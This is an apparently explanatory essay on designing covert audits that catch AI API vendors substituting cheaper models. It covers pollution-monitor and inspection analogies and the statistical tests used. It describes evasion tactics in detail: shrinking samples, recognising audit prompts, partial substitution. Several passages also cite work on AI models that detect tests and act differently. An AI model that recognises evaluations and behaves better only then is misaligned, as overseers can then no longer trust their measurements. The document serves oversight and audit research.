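### What happened on unwatched days

American air monitoring is a long-running test of fixed schedules. The EPA holds counties to national limits on fine particles, and a county that exceeds them faces tighter rules on its factories and may lose highway funding. Many monitoring sites collect particles on filters that someone has to fetch and analyse, so the EPA lets them run one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In 1993 it estimated that this schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

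Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) uses satellite measurements of airborne particles to compare watched and unwatched days under this schedule, around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was level across the five unwatched days and 1.6% lower on the sixth, watched day, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

An ordinary cause would have to follow the same six-day cycle, and it is hard to think of one. Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create it. He found none near sites that monitored every day, or near more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Near 490 sites that eventually shut down, the gap was about 2.1% while they were running. It disappeared after they shut down because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored, which suggests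 that polluters had been cutting back for the monitor rather than moving the same activity to another day.

The average hides how much the gap depended on recent pollution. The gap was over 7% when a county's reading for the previous month was above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. An auditor who looks for a behaviour gap across all of a vendor's customers could miss one that opens only when the vendor is close to failing a requirement, such as a service target or a safety threshold.

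Zou's evidence also points to local governments. They share the penalties and see last month's readings, which factories rarely see. He examined 6,232 public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, and found that governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap, but it shows that an announced audit can prompt help from people the auditor hadn't considered. In the AI market, a reseller might have similar reasons to help its supplier pass.

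Doubling the frequency seemed to help. At sites that ran one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at such sites when they were far from any daily monitor. He considers a random schedule the natural fix, but notes that crews need notice to collect filters and that a list of random dates the EPA drew up in advance could leak from local governments to local polluters. Testing an AI service needs no crew, so a customer can keep a random schedule secret much more easily.

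At other monitors, the pollution came first and then the monitoring stopped. In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a nearby Jersey City fire station was down for 13 days around the same time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked at whether an air quality monitor in Jersey City missed more readings on days with bad air. State agencies run these monitors themselves, and many also forecast air quality, so they know when a bad day is coming. The rules typically let each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it judges compliance. The Jersey City monitor usually delivered 88%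 of its scheduled readings, but that share fell by 28 percentage points on the days of 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014.

The group then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 68 honest monitors would have looked suspicious by chance, so the group compared each monitor's record with what it would have shown if the alerts had fallen on random dates, and corrected for the number of tests. It found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Chance would not favour particular cities, so the clusters are less likely to be accidental.

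The gaps could have an innocent explanation. EPA officials suggested to the group that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. But the gaps mattered whatever the motive. The group estimated that fine-particle pollution was above the level of the annual limit on 23% of the missing days at the suspicious monitors.

Data from an AI vendor can also go missing. The vendor's logs can be incomplete for a busy week, or its service can return errors when an auditor sends a large batch of prompts. An auditor who drops those cases assumes they were like the others, as the EPA did with missing days. It is better to record how often data goes missing and check whether that happens more when the results would probably be bad.

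### When the vendor reports on itself

Much oversight of large technology companies relies on figures the companies report themselves, which an auditor checks from time to time. For example, a vendor might report every six months how many harmful requests its model refused. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate this arrangement over twelve rounds, with the European Union's rules for large online platforms in mind.

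In each round, the vendor reports a rate between 0 and 1 and the number of cases behind it, either 1,000 or 100. The true rate changes slightly from round to round. In the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true rate and raises a flag if the reported rate differs from it by more than a fixed tolerance plus 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), where *m* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of cases. The second term allows for chance, since a rate from a small sample is less precise.

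That allowance lets a vendor avoid detection by supplying fewer cases. Suppose the vendor reports a rate of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.45, and the tolerance is zero. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 0.031, so the auditor flags the misreport of 0.05. With 100 cases, the threshold is 0.098, so the same misreport passes, and auditing every round would not help. The misreport would pass with any sample of up to 384 cases.

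The table shows the average number of rounds, over 30 runs, before the auditor caught each of three kinds of misreporting. In all three, the vendor knows the basic audit schedule.

| What the vendor does | Audit every third round | Same, plus a minimum sample of 500 | Audit every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 in every round | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adds 0.05 only in rounds without a scheduled audit | Never | Never | Never |
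| Adds 0.05 and cuts the sample to 100 | Never | 2 | Never |

The minimum sample closes the small-sample loophole, because the auditor flags any report with fewer than 500 cases whatever its rate. Under escalation, the auditor takes longer to catch the vendor that always adds 0.05, but leaves only four rounds unaudited, compared with eight under the fixed schedule. The auditor also audits the small-sample vendor more often, but escalation alone can never formally flag it, because the gap stays within the wider threshold. Neither measure catches a vendor that is honest whenever it expects an audit. That vendor shows no gap, so escalation never starts.

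An auditor can catch that vendor by keeping the schedule private. Burnat and Davidson had the auditor pick four of the twelve rounds at random. When the vendor knew which four, it was never caught. For the case where it did not know, they tested two other tactics. A vendor that added 0.05 in every round was caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed at a schedule and behaved in those rounds was caught after 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. Publishing the policy ("four random rounds out of twelve") did not weaken the audits as long as the dates stayed secret. This is useful because commitment requires the vendor to know the policy.

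The simulation makes auditing easier by giving the auditor the true rate, which a real auditor rarely learns exactly. Burnat and Davidson also chose the numbers to trigger each trick and gave the vendor no profits or penalties, so the results can't show how often companies use these tricks or whether they would profit from them.

Repeated audits raise the chance of a false alarm. An honest vendor whose reports vary by chance was flagged in about 5% of audits, which gives it roughly an 18% chance of at least one flag over four audits. A standard correction for repeated tests kept that chance to 6.5% or less, but the auditor then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a vendor that calculated its rate five ways and reported the most flattering one.

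A minimum sample rule will flag some honest vendors because they have fewer than 500 relevant cases. It also leaves a smaller loophole, since a vendor that reports exactly 500 cases can still misstate a rate of 0.5 by up to 0.044 without being flagged. Auditors can do better by also comparing each report with the previous one. If a rate that used to be based on 1,000 cases is suddenly based on 500, the auditor should ask what happened to the others.

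## Making an audit look like ordinary use

Even if an overseer chooses audit dates at random and keeps them secret, the vendor may still recognise each audit when it arrives. The request might come from a new account or contain a question from a well-known public test. Secret dates then help little, because the vendor can wait until it recognises an audit and behave well only then.

In the running example, the vendor that recognises nine audits in ten behaves for the whole of any month in which it spots one. A cleverer vendor would supply the promised model only for the test requests, perhaps a few hundred of them, and keep substituting in the rest of that month's traffic. It then keeps nearly all of its $4,000 saving, and only one audit in ten can catch it. To deter a 10% substitution, the customer who would leave only one time in ten must now audit in about 97% of months (4,000/(0.1 × 0.69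 × 60,000)), up from 52%. If the vendor recognises more than about 90.3% of audits, even auditing every month will not deter it.

### A limit on the behaviour gap

Besides the text of a request, the vendor sees the account and its age, the payment method, the network address, the settings, the time of day and whatever the account sent before. Let *z* stand for all of this, including the text. Let *A*(*z*) be the share of audit requests that look like *z* to the vendor, and *O*(*z*) the share of ordinary requests that do. Let *h*(*z*) be the probability that the vendor keeps its promise when it sees *z*. The vendor can choose any *h*, but it must keep its promise with the same probability on requests that look identical to it, because it can't tell them apart.

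1. The vendor keeps its promise in a share Σ *A*(*z*)*h*(*z*) of audited dealings and Σ *O*(*z*)*h*(*z*) of ordinary ones, adding up over every possible *z*.
2. The behaviour gap is the difference, Σ [*A*(*z*) − *O*(*z*)]*h*(*z*).
3. Since *h*(*z*) lies between 0 and 1, the vendor makes the gap as large as possible by always keeping its promise where *A*(*z*) is larger than *O*(*z*), and never keeping it elsewhere. So the gap cannot exceed the sum of *A*(*z*) − *O*(*z*) over the cases that are commoner in audits.
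4. That sum is the *total variation distance* between audit traffic and ordinary traffic. Because each set of shares adds up to 1, the excess in some cases equals the shortfall in the others, so the distance is also half the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs.

Here is an invented example with only three kinds of request.

| What the vendor sees | Share of audit requests | Share of ordinary requests |
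|---|---|---|
| Usual account, office hours | 40% | 70% |
| Usual account, at night | 10% | 25% |
| Account less than a month old | 50% | 5% |

The differences are 30, 15 and 45 percentage points, and half their sum is 45. A vendor that honours its promise only for new accounts does so in 50% of audits and 5% of ordinary dealings, a gap of 45 points. No other rule produces a larger gap. If the vendor also honours its promise at night, the gap is 60% minus 30%, or 30 points.

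The overseer can also use the limit to work out from audits how often a vendor keeps its promise in ordinary dealings. If the vendor keeps its promise in 98% of audits, and the distance between audit and ordinary traffic is 5 percentage points, then it keeps its promise in at least 93% of ordinary dealings, give or take sampling error. If the distance is 45 points, that minimum falls to 53%.

Small clues add up when the vendor can link requests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, warns that weak signs of a test may be enough for reliable switching once they accumulate. Suppose that 60% of audit requests and 50% of ordinary ones have some harmless-looking feature, such as a numbered list. The distance is 10 points for one request but about 69 for a hundred independent requests from the same account, because the vendor can count the lists. The *z* in the proof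 therefore has to cover the account's whole history.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar limit for a different problem, an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test. It uses *mutual information*, which measures how much the model can learn from a request about whether it is being tested. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, the gap is at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the mutual information in natural-logarithm units. An *I* of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 20 points. This limit is looser than the total variation distance. When recognition is perfect, it allows a gap of 118 points, which is more than the largest possible gap of 100.

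### Measuring how much an audit stands out

An auditor can estimate the distance by sorting requests into categories and comparing how often each category occurs in the audit and in ordinary use. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) does this for the tasks developers use to evaluate AI agents and the tasks the agents later receive in use. It fixes the categories before looking at the data, samples each source and takes half the sum of the differences, as above. Broad categories hide differences within them, while narrow categories with few requests in each produce differences by chance.

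Another way to estimate the distance is to mix audit requests with an equal number of ordinary ones and have a person or an AI model sort them. The best possible sorter's accuracy is 50% plus half the distance, so if a sorter is right 60% of the time on a large pile, the distance is at least 20 points. A sorter that does no better than chance is weaker evidence that the distance is small, because a better sorter may exist.

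*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a version of this check, in which the institute tested whether models could distinguish its evaluations from records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The real records let the institute separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings, such as the files and tools the model could see. Santos-Grueiro lists prompt structure, formatting and access to tools among the differences that can reveal a test, and cites experiments in which models still recognized tests at better than chance after researchers removed the explicit signs.

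A classifier that reads only the text of requests can't detect differences in accounts and payments, and the auditor can't compare features that it doesn't know the vendor records. Any estimate of the distance between audit requests and ordinary ones is therefore likely to be too low, so it is safest to draw both from the same source.

### Design choices and their costs

A customer can make an audit indistinguishable from ordinary use by choosing which requests to audit after the vendor has answered them. The customer draws a random sample of last month's real requests and compares the vendor's answers with a reference. Nobody had picked those requests when the vendor answered them, so the vendor had no way to tell them from the rest.

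An audit can pass for ordinary use only if its test works with one answer to each request, since real customers seldom ask the same thing ten times. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends the vendor 100 prompts once each and compares each answer with 100 answers to the same prompt from the auditor's own copy of the model. An older method that the paper uses for comparison sends ten prompts ten times each, which a vendor could notice.

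Sampling past requests may not expose a cheap model, because ordinary requests are often easy and the cheap model may answer them about as well as the promised one. In *replaying*, the customer instead picks difficult requests from its logs and sends them again. A vendor that keeps records can recognise an exact copy, so the customer should change names, dates and figures. It also has to avoid outdated requests, such as a question about last year's budget.

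An outside auditor with no traffic of its own has to write prompts or borrow them. Zhu and colleagues borrowed theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These look like ordinary use, but anyone can download them, so a vendor could keep a list of them. Cai and colleagues describe how a vendor could compare each request with known test questions, by exact match or by similarity in meaning, and send the matches to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tested their method against a vendor that knows how it works.

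An auditor can get around a vendor's list of known audit prompts by writing new ones, which has become cheap. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits relays with obscure factual questions that different models tend to answer differently. Generating 3,696 questions for six expensive models cost $7.07 in total, or about a fifth of a cent each. One audit then cost at most $0.67 in API fees, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried. If an auditor generates its own questions, the vendor can read the published method without learning what they are.

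The standard format of these audits, up to ten fill-in-the-blank questions per request, is rather conspicuous. Fang and colleagues tried four other formats, including single questions in plain language, and each caught every substitution they tested with no false alarms. But whether a prompt looks ordinary depends on the account, and a stream of trivia questions would stand out coming from a law firm that normally sends contracts. Fang and colleagues also say that the method offers no security against a vendor that recognises its questions perfectly.

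The account an auditor uses matters as much as the text of the questions. Fang and colleagues assume that a relay may choose the model by account, time or server load as well as by the question. Seven of the relays they audited sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low price and a higher one. Five of the seven gave answers inconsistent with the reference at the low price, and one did at the higher price. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the counts were two and one. The cause could be something other than substitution, but an auditor who bought only the higher-priced service would have learned little about what customers paying the low price were getting.

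The auditor should buy the same service as ordinary customers, pay for it the same way, and use the account for real work before the audit starts. This costs money and takes months. Borrowing accounts from volunteers who already use the service is easier, provided they keep the audit secret.

Spreading an audit's requests over time hides their volume. A customer that sends 20,000 requests a month averages about 28 an hour. An audit of 680 requests would be hard to miss if they all arrived in one hour, but spread over a month they add less than one an hour. However, the audit takes longer, and if the vendor changes its behaviour halfway through, the result will average the two periods together.

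Finally, the vendor should not know who designs the audit. A vendor's sales staff probably know the customer's technical team, may have helped it set up its tests, and hear when the customer is unhappy. An outside designer who publishes nothing under the customer's name and uses ordinary accounts gives the vendor less to look for. But the designer will need access to the customer's traffic and time to learn what normal requests look like. It is better if the customer's employees who deal with the vendor every week do not know about the audit.

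### The two-arm audit

A covert audit alone may find that the vendor performs badly, but it cannot show whether the vendor performs better when it knows it is being watched. To measure that, the auditor can send the same tasks in two *arms*. In the announced arm, the customer tells the vendor that an evaluation is coming and which account it will use. In the covert arm, the tasks arrive through an ordinary account with nothing to identify them as a test. The auditor grades each answer as a success or a failure and tests whether the success rates differ by more than chance would explain.

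Auditors should send the covert copy of a task before the announced one, because otherwise the vendor can store the announced copy and recognise the covert one. They should send both kinds at similar times of day, because a busy server may affect the answers. Whoever marks the answers should not know which ones came from covert tasks.

Suppose the auditor wants to tell a 90% success rate in the announced arm from 85% in the covert one, with a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The number of tasks needed in each arm is roughly

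*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these figures, *n* is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 tasks per arm.

If the promised model succeeds on 90% of the tasks and the substitute on 40%, a 10% substitution would lower the success rate by five points. A good substitute is much harder to catch. If it succeeds on 80%, the success rate in the covert arm drops only to 89%, and the auditor needs about 14,700 tasks per arm. Hard tasks are worth looking for because they separate the models most.

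The auditor also needs more tasks if the vendor recognises some of the covert requests. If it recognises half of them, the covert success rate rises from 85% to 87.5%, and the auditor needs about 2,500 tasks per arm to detect the remaining gap. If an auditor finds no difference with 680 tasks per arm, the vendor may be honest, or it may have recognised some of the covert requests.

Sending the same tasks in both arms can reduce the number of tasks needed. The auditor then looks only at the tasks where one arm succeeded and the other failed, and checks whether those failures fall mostly in the covert arm. If the results differ on 10% of tasks, with the same five-point gap overall, about 310 tasks are enough. Nobody knows beforehand how often the results will differ, so it is sensible to plan for 680 tasks and run a small pilot to estimate it.

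Because both arms use the same text, a difference in their results points to something else, such as the account or the timing. An AI model that reacts to test-like wording will react in both arms, so this comparison won't detect it. To test for that, the auditor has to vary the wording and keep the account the same. The auditor should also compare both arms with a reference, in case the vendor defects on everyone.

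### Surprise inspections in other industries

Restaurant inspections in Las Vegas provide an accidental comparison between audits with and without warning. The local health authority inspects every food business at least once a year without notice. But many restaurants share a casino, hotel or shopping mall, and an inspector who comes for one often inspects several on the same visit. The first restaurant has no warning, while the others can hear that an inspector is in the building.

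*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared each restaurant's inspections when it came first, and so had no warning, with its inspections when it came later and had some. The data covered 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants by 129 inspectors between 2014 and early 2020, and the comparison controlled for the inspector, hour and date. Restaurants averaged 5.7 penalty points with some warning and about 1.2 more (21%) without it. On visits without warning, inspectors also found 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly tied to food poisoning, and 15% more of the next most serious kind.

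A simple comparison without those allowances gives a much larger difference, 46% more points, so part of that gap came from which restaurants tended to be inspected first. Makofske also tested whether tired inspectors, repeat visits or the choice of order could explain the result, and largely ruled them out. The effect is modest, since a restaurant can collect ten points and usually still get an A grade, but the restaurants had very little warning.

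The extra violations were mostly ones that staff could fix quickly. There was no clear difference in the most serious hazards, many of which nobody could fix in a few hours. Model substitution is like the quickly fixed violations because a vendor can stop it at once. Makofske warns that if regulators inspect more often wherever they have found problems, and some firms can predict inspections, the extra inspections may go to the firms worst at predicting them instead of the worst offenders. A ranking of AI vendors by failed audits could likewise single out the vendors worst at predicting audits.

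The evidence from hospitals is more mixed. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited every public hospital in Denmark to join a randomised trial, and 23 (77%) agreed. They assigned 12 to unannounced accreditation visits and 11 to announced ones. The two groups met the performance indicators about equally well, according to PSNet's 2017 summary of the same title, from an American health agency.

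A trial with 23 hospitals could easily miss a modest difference. Weeks of notice may also not help hospitals much with standards that take months to meet. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* points out that the trial did not look at whether surprise visits change a hospital's safety culture. Australia ran its own trial in 2017 and later required short-notice inspections at all its hospitals, with around 48 hours' warning.

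The Danish trial compared notice with no notice, but staff in both groups could see the inspectors once they arrived. American data suggest that the inspectors' visible presence matters. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has made unannounced visits since 2006. Researchers compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during these visits from 2008 to 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Credentialing Resource Center's *Heard this week* (2017) quotes the study's conclusion that patients admitted during the visits had significantly lower mortality, especially at major teaching hospitals. Care seems to have improved while the inspectors were in the building, so even a surprise inspection can make ordinary care look better than it is.

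In mystery shopping, the business never learns which customer was the inspector, so it can't treat the inspector differently. The medical version uses *unannounced standardised patients*, people trained by researchers to pose as patients. In *Unannounced standardized patients* (Zabar, Hanley and colleagues, 2014), these visitors used a checklist of specific behaviours to score the medical assistants' safety practices, how easy it was to find their way around the clinic, and how well the doctor attended to them as patients. Of these examples, this is the closest to a covert AI audit. The study describes the care the visitors received but doesn't compare it with care during announced visits, so it can't be used to measure the gap between the two.

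### Objections to covert audits

Covert audits may break the vendor's terms of service, which can forbid customers to open accounts under another name, test the service systematically or publish the results. A customer with a contractual right to test avoids this problem. One without it can send only requests it would be entitled to send anyway, or check a sample of the answers it has already received, which requires no false account or extra requests. An outside researcher has no contract in which to negotiate a right to test, and may lose the account or face a legal claim. Fang and colleagues used small volumes and harmless questions, which reduce the burden on the vendor but don't settle whether the audit is allowed. A regulator with a legal power to make test purchases would have a stronger legal position.

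Replaying past requests can expose private material, such as medical details, legal documents or the names of the customer's clients. The vendor has already seen this material, but the auditor and whoever runs the reference may not have. If the promised model can be downloaded, the customer can run the reference on its own machines without showing the data to anyone else. Otherwise it can remove the personal details or write similar requests from scratch. Either change will make the audit traffic a little less like ordinary traffic, so the customer should measure the difference between them again. For very sensitive data I would accept a less convincing disguise and treat the result as correspondingly weaker evidence.

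The vendor might also object that an honest company could lose business over a false alarm. Fang and colleagues take this risk seriously enough to treat the false-alarm rate as their main safety measure, and they withheld the names of the relays. Another objection is that secret testing treats the vendor as a suspect. This is weaker if the overseer publishes its audit policy and applies it to every vendor, keeping only the dates, prompts and accounts secret. Like a routine restaurant inspection, an audit then doesn't imply suspicion of a particular business.

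A vendor that fails an audit should be able to check the evidence before anyone publishes it. The auditor can deposit the prompts, answers and times with a third party during the audit, then give them to the vendor, which can look for the requests in its own logs. This reveals the prompts and accounts to the vendor, so the auditor needs new ones. Replacing the prompts costs a few dollars, but building a new account with a convincing history may take months.

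## Testing whether the model and the bill are what was sold

After a vendor has answered a few hundred requests without knowing that anyone would check them, the auditor has to judge whether the promised model produced the answers. The method depends on what reference the auditor has to compare them with.

An auditor who runs a private copy of the model from its published *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) can see the probability of every possible next token, and so can measure how likely the model is to give each of the vendor's answers. A developer's endpoint usually returns only text. That is enough to check a relay, but a customer who buys directly from the developer can only check whether the service still behaves as it used to.

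### Simple checks that fail

Asking a model what it is does not reliably show whether it is the model that was sold. Cai and colleagues asked several open models, and copies stored at lower precision, identity questions 500 times each. The models named their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. They usually claimed another identity when given a hidden instruction to do so.

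Standard benchmarks don't distinguish a model from its reduced-precision copy either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the copy scored 77.8%.

Comparing answers word for word has the opposite fault, since it would flag every vendor. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness in two models and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies, probably because hardware and software differ slightly.

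Text classifiers also fail to detect reduced precision. The ones that Cai and colleagues trained for this were right 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers of the same kind were about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same family, so the method can still catch a crude substitution.

Token probabilities are a stronger signal when the vendor supplies them and the auditor has the model's weights. But four of the 11 vendors that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not supply them, and a vendor that wants to avoid scrutiny can stop doing so.

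### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model equality testing* needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the vendor and the reference several times each, then counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. Call that count *k*. The test statistic, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is

MMD² = E[*k*(*v*, *v*′)] + E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] − 2E[*k*(*v*, *r*)]

where *v* and *v*′ are two of the vendor's answers, *r* and *r*′ are two of the reference's, and E is the average over such pairs. Suppose two vendor answers agree at 12 positions on average, two reference answers also agree at 12, and a vendor answer agrees with a reference answer at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. If one model had written everything, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be near zero.

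To see how large the statistic can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "vendor" and "reference" among the answers, recalculates, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The auditor flags the vendor if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a statistic as large as the real one.

The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues needs the weights, but it sends each prompt to the vendor only once.

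1. The auditor's copy writes 100 answers to each of 100 prompts.
2. The auditor scores every answer, including the vendor's, by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each token stood. The score is the average logarithm of that position.
3. For each prompt, the auditor finds the share of the copy's answers that score below the vendor's answer, breaking ties at random. Call this share *r*.
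4. If the promised model wrote the vendor's answers, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic.

With the *n* values of *r* sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest. Take four prompts, for simplicity. Values of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 are nicely spread and give 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 mean that the vendor's answers are consistently odder than the copy's, and give 0.61. An honest vendor exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would flag the second set.

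Zhu and colleagues report the test's average power over all substitution shares, from none of the requests to all of them. For three models, the averages were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64 against copies stored in 4 bits per number, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13 against 8-bit copies. The false-alarm rate was set at 0.05, so the test was nearly useless against 8-bit copies.

### What mixing does to a test

A vendor can weaken both tests by answering some requests with the promised model. Let *ρ* be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and let *P* and *S* be the distributions of answers from the promised model and the substitute.

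1. The vendor's answers follow the mixture (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρS*.
2. Subtracting *P* leaves *ρ*(*S* − *P*), so the difference from the promised model shrinks in proportion to *ρ*.
3. MMD² is a squared distance, so it shrinks in proportion to *ρ*².

At 10% substitution, only 1% of the full signal remains, while the random noise is about as large as before. The Cramér–von Mises statistic has the same weakness because it also adds up squared differences.

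Results in *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fit this rule. The paper uses a related squared distance to compare GPT-4o with mixtures of GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. In units of 0.00001, the distance was 6.7 when all requests went to the cheaper model and 0.75, from chance alone, when none did. The rule predicts 0.75 + (6.7 − 0.75)/4, or about 2.2, when half do. The measured distance was 2.5, which the paper's test could not distinguish from chance.

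Cai and colleagues saw the same decline in model equality testing. They mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from its 8-bit copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Against reduced-precision copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when all the answers came from the copy.

### Honest vendors differ too

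Two honest vendors can get different outputs from the same weights because they use different levels of randomness, penalties for repeating words, numerical precision, or *system prompts* (standing instructions that the vendor adds to each request). Few vendors document all of these settings. An auditor who treats any difference from one reference as evidence of substitution will accuse honest vendors.

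Wang and colleagues tested this on five small models. They added a hidden system prompt, which was a single space, one short sentence or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They kept the weights the same, so any alarm was false. Model equality testing raised false alarms in 10 of the 15 trials, and the rank test did in 8. Adding a single space made model equality testing reject three of the five models.

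Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials with role instructions, retrieved documents and different levels of randomness. Model equality testing raised false alarms in 29 of them, and LLMmap, the tool used in the shadow-API study, did so in 19. LLMmap also raised false alarms in 5 of 16 trials without any such changes. Both LLMmap rates are far above the 3% that the shadow-API study measured on its own endpoints, so some of the mismatches it found could be false alarms.

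Both groups were promoting their own tests, and Fang and colleagues had adapted the competing tests to their setting, which may have made those tests perform worse. But similar problems appear elsewhere. Cai and colleagues note that the MMD can be large even for a reputable vendor. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing rejected one company's Mistral service in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

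This also makes older field results hard to interpret. According to Wang and colleagues, the original study of model equality testing flagged 11 of 31 commercial services selling Llama models. Some of the 11 may have been serving a different model, but others may only have added a system prompt.

An auditor can protect honest vendors by raising the test's threshold until every legitimate setting passes, but the test then catches fewer defectors. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated model equality testing and the rank test against 18 legitimate configurations of one model and 16 of another. Both tests then had zero power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. A published power figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows which honest vendors the test would have flagged.

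### Counting the odd answers

The TokenRhythm team observes that an honest vendor's settings shift all its answers together, whereas partial substitution puts a few very odd answers among normal ones. Their test removes the common shift and counts the remaining odd answers. It needs the weights, but only one answer per prompt.

1. *Score each answer.* The surprise of a token is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the auditor's copy gave it. Let *s* be a token's actual surprise, *H* the average surprise the copy expects at that point, and σ² the variance. The answer's score is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*)/√Σσ², adding up over its tokens. A typical answer scores near 0, and few score above 3.
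2. *Remove the common shift.* The level of randomness in a model's answers depends on a setting called *temperature*. The auditor tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero.
3. *Count the answers that still score above 3.*
4. *Compare the count with a threshold.* The auditor's copy answers other prompts under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that only about 5% of them exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts.

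This test counts odd answers. As the substitution share shrinks, the count falls in proportion to the share rather than to its square, which is probably why the test keeps some power where the others have none.

The team collected answers from 26 endpoints that it classed as honest. Of these, 17 sold Qwen3.8-27B and nine sold Gemma-4-31B-it, two models whose weights anyone can download. Some answers were short, up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and others ran up to 400 tokens with the vendor's own settings. The substitute for Qwen was its previous release, bought from an independent vendor, and the substitute for Gemma was a cheaper model from the same family. The table shows the results with 10% substitution.

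| Model and answers | Worst false-alarm rate, 200 requests | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 6.9% comes from a single endpoint and is above the 5% that the threshold is meant to guarantee, so the configurations evidently did not cover everything an honest vendor does. When the team left out the configurations that penalise repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits.

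Other substitutes were mostly easier to catch. Over all 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length, the median power was 0.99. But with long answers, the test almost always missed the previous Qwen release when the team bought it from the developer's own platform instead of the independent vendor. Power against 10% substitution was zero at both 200 and 400 requests, and against 25% substitution it was only 0.07. With short answers, the test caught the platform's version slightly more often than the independent vendor's, with a power of 0.42 at 200 requests. The two vendors presumably ran the same weights, so the difference probably lies in their settings. An auditor can't know in advance which version a cheating vendor would use.

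The power figures come from simulation. The team mixed real answers from the substitutes with answers from its own copy of the promised model, run under default settings. A real vendor's genuine answers would carry that vendor's own quirks. The team also substituted at random, but a vendor could substitute only on requests that the cheaper model handles well. The 26 endpoints were counted as honest based on what the vendors advertised and a short check of one setting, and nobody verified what they were running.

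The team set aside ten other endpoints, which used 4-bit weights, had a disclosed system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The test flagged one vendor in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, even though it had disclosed its system prompt. The auditor should therefore read the documentation first and add any disclosed prompt to the legitimate configurations.

### One audit from prompts to verdict

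Suppose the customer in the running example is buying Qwen3.8-27B and draws a random sample of 200 requests that the vendor answered last month.

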